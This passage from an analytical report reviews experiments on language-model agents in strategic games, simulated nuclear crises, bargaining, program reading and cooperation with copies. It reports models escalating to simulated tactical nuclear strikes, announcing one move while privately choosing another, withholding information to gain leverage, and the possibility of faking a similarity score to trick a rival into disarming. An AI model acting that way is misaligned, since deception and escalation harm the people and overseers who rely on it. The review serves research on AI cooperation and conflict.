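Patell and Guest are more hopeful about avoiding war when the other side is uncertain. A government may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it for conquest. The government may also expect to catch up, in which case a promise not to conquer it needs to last only until then. Suppose it would attack if it saw more than a 30 per cent chance of being conquered. Measures that lowered its estimate from 40 to 20 per cent would prevent the war without guaranteeing its safety.

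## What have experiments with current AI agents shown?

Most of today's AI agents run on large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. Researchers have had these models play simple dilemmas, run imaginary firms and lead nuclear powers through simulated crises. The models often attack when they could stay at peace. But the experiments rarely require them to give up other resources to arm, so they provide less evidence about arming than about fighting.

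### Arming and escalation

The experiment that comes closest to testing arming is already old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models led countries in a simulation that scored each country's military capacity. One of the available actions raised the score by 1, and disarmament lowered it by 1. All the models tended to raise their scores in every scenario, although disarming would have improved other things, such as political stability. The baseline economic model also predicts that rivals will arm, but by a particular amount. Because the score moved by one step per action, it can't show whether the language models armed more or less than predicted.

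Newer experiments mostly study attacks. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose each period between attacking and doing nothing. He gave them a ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The first attack ended the game. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games against copies of themselves under each of four sets of rules.

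| Rules | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Two agents, ten periods announced | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Two agents that can send messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

These averages combine models that behaved very differently. Under the first set of rules, Claude Sonnet never attacked, while the other three models went to war in 52 of their 60 games. Adding a third agent makes war more likely partly because there is one more agent that could start it. But each agent was also more likely to attack. About 62 per cent of agents did so in the three-agent games, compared with 49 per cent in the two-agent games of unknown length.

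In Chupilkin's experiment, announcing the end of the game led to war every time. His agents had no arms to pay for, and an attack ended the benefits of peace, so a longer future could only favour restraint. McBride and Skaperdas found the opposite pattern in people, who chose conflict more often when a game was likely to continue, but in their game a victory saved the cost of arming in every later period. Chupilkin's result therefore doesn't test whether patient agents would fight to avoid that cost.

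In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it would do and then privately chose what it actually did. Its options ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Claude reached tactical nuclear strikes or beyond in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

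No AI model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. In the economists' models, a side that expects heavy losses from war should accept a worse division to avoid it. The refusal to concede may be only weak evidence against the assumption that agents weigh gains against losses, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, and an AI model that cared only about winning would have had little to gain from a compromise.

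Payne also found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and that conflict accelerated when both sides found each other credible. This gives some reason to doubt that credible threats produce quick settlements. But the experiment didn't test binding commitments, because the models could only build a reputation and were always free to act differently from what they had announced.

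GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is full-scale nuclear war, its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change. He also gave one of the two states a risk-tolerant leader, and some of the aggression may have come from playing that role. Both states began with their arsenals, so the models decided how to use weapons but not how many to buy.

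Two other experiments resemble the economists' contests more closely. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields. People outperformed language models. The baseline model assumes that each party can find its best reply, and this result suggests that current language models are not especially good at that. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied a game in which firms choose how much to produce. Each firm's extra output lowers the price for everyone, so self-interested firms produce more than is good for them as a group, much as rivals arm too much. The language models tended to cooperate instead, provided that the prompt covered several rounds and didn't present the game as one where one side's gain is the other's loss. If they treated arming the same way, they would arm less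 than the theory predicts.

How selfishly a model plays seems to depend heavily on who made it, so self-interest is partly a choice that developers make. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models all fell between 69 and 72 per cent, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 per cent.

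*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models deliberately withheld information even when they had nothing to lose by sharing it. OpenAI's o3 used terms like "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task included no market. This resembles building up a threat point before anyone has proposed bargaining.

### Reading code and making commitments

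Program equilibrium requires agents that can understand each other's programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked 12 models to read the code of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code.

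In the earlier bargaining example, inspection began to prevent wars once it was right more than 60 per cent of the time. Language models may therefore already read simple programs well enough to reduce the role of private information. But nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader, and they were far simpler than the neural network that contains a modern agent's goals.

In an experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each program could read its rival's code, and the agents could rewrite their programs after every match. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The researchers calculated which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common.

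In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players can collect coins at each other's expense, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. Open code therefore made cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from reading code, because it compared agents with different instructions, not agents with and without access to each other's programs. The programs also relied less on their rivals' code after the first match, as agents turned to simple strategies that respond to past moves. Those strategies need repeated encounters, so they wouldn't protect an agent that could lose everything in the first attack.

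In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a language model repeatedly revised its program in response to the other player's code, using its scores and automatic error checks to guide each revision. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. Players in such games mainly need to make compatible choices, so the results show that agents can adapt to each other's code, but not that they would stay unarmed when arming would benefit them.

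The evidence on enforceable agreements is stronger. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four dilemmas. When the models played only once and couldn't make agreements, they defected throughout. The study then tested several remedies. One was a contract, which let the players agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. Another was a mediator with a public plan, which acted for any player that chose to delegate to it. Delegating was a form of conditional commitment, because the mediator's actions depended on who else had delegated.

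Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Repeating the game helped much less when the models kept meeting new partners. All these remedies produced more cooperation when the researchers simulated competition in which successful models spread. These results support the economists' view that rivals fail to cooperate because they lack enforceable contracts. However, the experimenters enforced every contract perfectly, so the models didn't have to build a system of enforcement, check for hidden resources or worry that a partner would replace its program.

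In Chupilkin's games, the share that ended in war fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent when agents could send messages, although promises made in them were not binding. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and nearly all the wars began in the first period. The number of first-period wars still fell from 51 to 33, so the models must have responded to the prospect of communicating, or to the way the new prompt described the game.

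### Do copies act as one party?

Chupilkin's agents all played against copies of themselves, although his prompt described the rival only as another agent. In 25 of the 80 two-agent games of unknown length, one copy attacked while the other did nothing. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to threatening a copy of itself with a strategic nuclear strike. As Arbel and colleagues argued, identical weights don't make two agents a single party, and they don't ensure that both make the same choice.

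Agents might behave differently if they knew how alike they were. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and never at 100 per cent. The researchers took only ten samples of each decision, so small differences mean little.

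The models that cooperated did so without adopting a shared goal. In their written reasoning, they focused on their own payoffs and, as similarity rose, increasingly treated the partner's choice as likely to match their own. This is the evidential reasoning that could stop two near-identical agents from arming. Kundu and colleagues describe it with b, the probability that a rival will make the same change of strategy as the agent. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates alone. An agent that switches from mutual defection to cooperation therefore has an expected payoff of 2b instead of 1, so switching is better when b is above ½.

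Applying the same idea to the baseline model gives a rough prediction for arming, although Kundu and colleagues didn't make this calculation. Suppose decisiveness is m = 1 and both parties have G units of arms. If party 1 adds a unit and its rival doesn't, party 1 gains (R − G)/(2G) − ½. If the rival adds one too, the odds stay the same and each party loses one unit of goods. Party 1 stops arming where

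(1 − b) × [(R − G)/(2G) − ½] = b

which gives

G = (1 − b)R / 2

With R = 100, agents that put b at 0.7 would each arm with 15 units instead of 50. Greater similarity steadily reduces arming in this model, but in the prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference until b exceeds ½.

However, meaningless similarity scores could also lead the models to cooperate. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated when scores were high, even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated such scores as meaningless, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. An agent that could fake a high score might therefore persuade its rival to disarm, then attack it.

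Whether the models cooperated depended largely on the choice of test when Kundu and colleagues used real measurements of similarity. When the scores came from the models' answers to moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than with mediation. When the scores came from a difficult academic exam, the same models almost always defected.

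Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how AI models cooperate in a group. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a shared pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Two players with a single shared goal would contribute everything, because that produces the highest total. The researchers told some models that they were playing against themselves, which was false in the two-player games.

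Telling models that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions by up to about 4 points, but not always in the same direction. When Claude Sonnet 4 and its opponent were both instructed to maximise their own points, Claude contributed about 3.3 points more if told that it was playing against itself. This difference fell to 0.5 points when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name. For Llama 4 and Qwen3, the revised prompts turned an increase of 2 points or more into a small decrease.

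The researchers also had four real copies of each model play together. With instructions to pursue the common good, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing with copies of itself, but telling it made no significant difference when its instructions were selfish. Copies of Llama 4 with neutral instructions ended up contributing almost nothing, whether or not they were told. If copies free-ride on one another like this, a group of them would arm less than a single actor with the same resources.

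### From laboratory games to capable agents

The wording of prompts affects results throughout these experiments. Some of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated less when the prompt described how different their partner was rather than how similar. A percentage from any of these studies therefore applies only to a model given a particular prompt. Comparisons within one experiment, such as the effect of adding contracts, are more informative, but they still depend on how the researchers described the change.

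The models often play differently from people, even though they learned from human writing. In studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. Every model in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) either cooperated much more than that or never cooperated. People's contributions to a shared pool usually decline over repeated rounds, but only one of the twelve models showed this pattern.

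Human writing also includes game theory textbooks. When Chupilkin announced the length of the game, Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction, the textbook method of reasoning from the last period to the first. A model that recognises a famous game may repeat the standard answer without working it out, and its behaviour is then weak evidence of how much it would arm in an unfamiliar rivalry.

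The models also had nothing real at stake, because Payne's nuclear wars were simulated and the points in the other games had no value outside them. An agent that needed its computing power to finish a task might take fewer risks than one playing for points. It might also be more willing to attack a rival that threatened to take that power away.

More capable agents could be closer to the economists' self-interested actor. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models that reason step by step before answering cooperate less than models that don't. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found much the same in games with a shared pool. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in one-off dilemmas with or without such reasoning. But when contracts or mediators were available, self-interest was also the models' main reason for cooperating.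 Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, which can recommend cooperating with a near-copy because it will probably make the same choice. Future agents might therefore cooperate less with strangers and more with near-copies, although this extrapolates from a small number of models.

### The missing test of arming

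A brief search found no published experiment in which language models divide resources between production and arms. A simple test would give two language models 100 units each, tell them the contest function and let them choose how many units to spend on arms. The experimenter would repeat this with different values of m, the decisiveness of the contest. The baseline theory predicts that each side's spending on arms will rise from 20 units when m is ¼ to 80 when m is 4. The theory assumes that agents adjust their spending to m, so a language model that spent 50 units every time would not fit it and might be splitting its resources in half out of habit.

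Some versions could replace arms with lawyers or advertising, so that the models are less likely to recognise the game. Others could make one party twice as productive, since the theory predicts that the more productive party will arm less. A second stage would let the models settle or fight after seeing each other's arms, so that the experimenter could measure arming and fighting separately. The experimenter could then change one condition at a time, letting the models read each other's programs, sign a binding limit on arms or learn that they are copies of each other. The endowment could also be the computing budget that each agent needs for its own task, so that each has something to lose.
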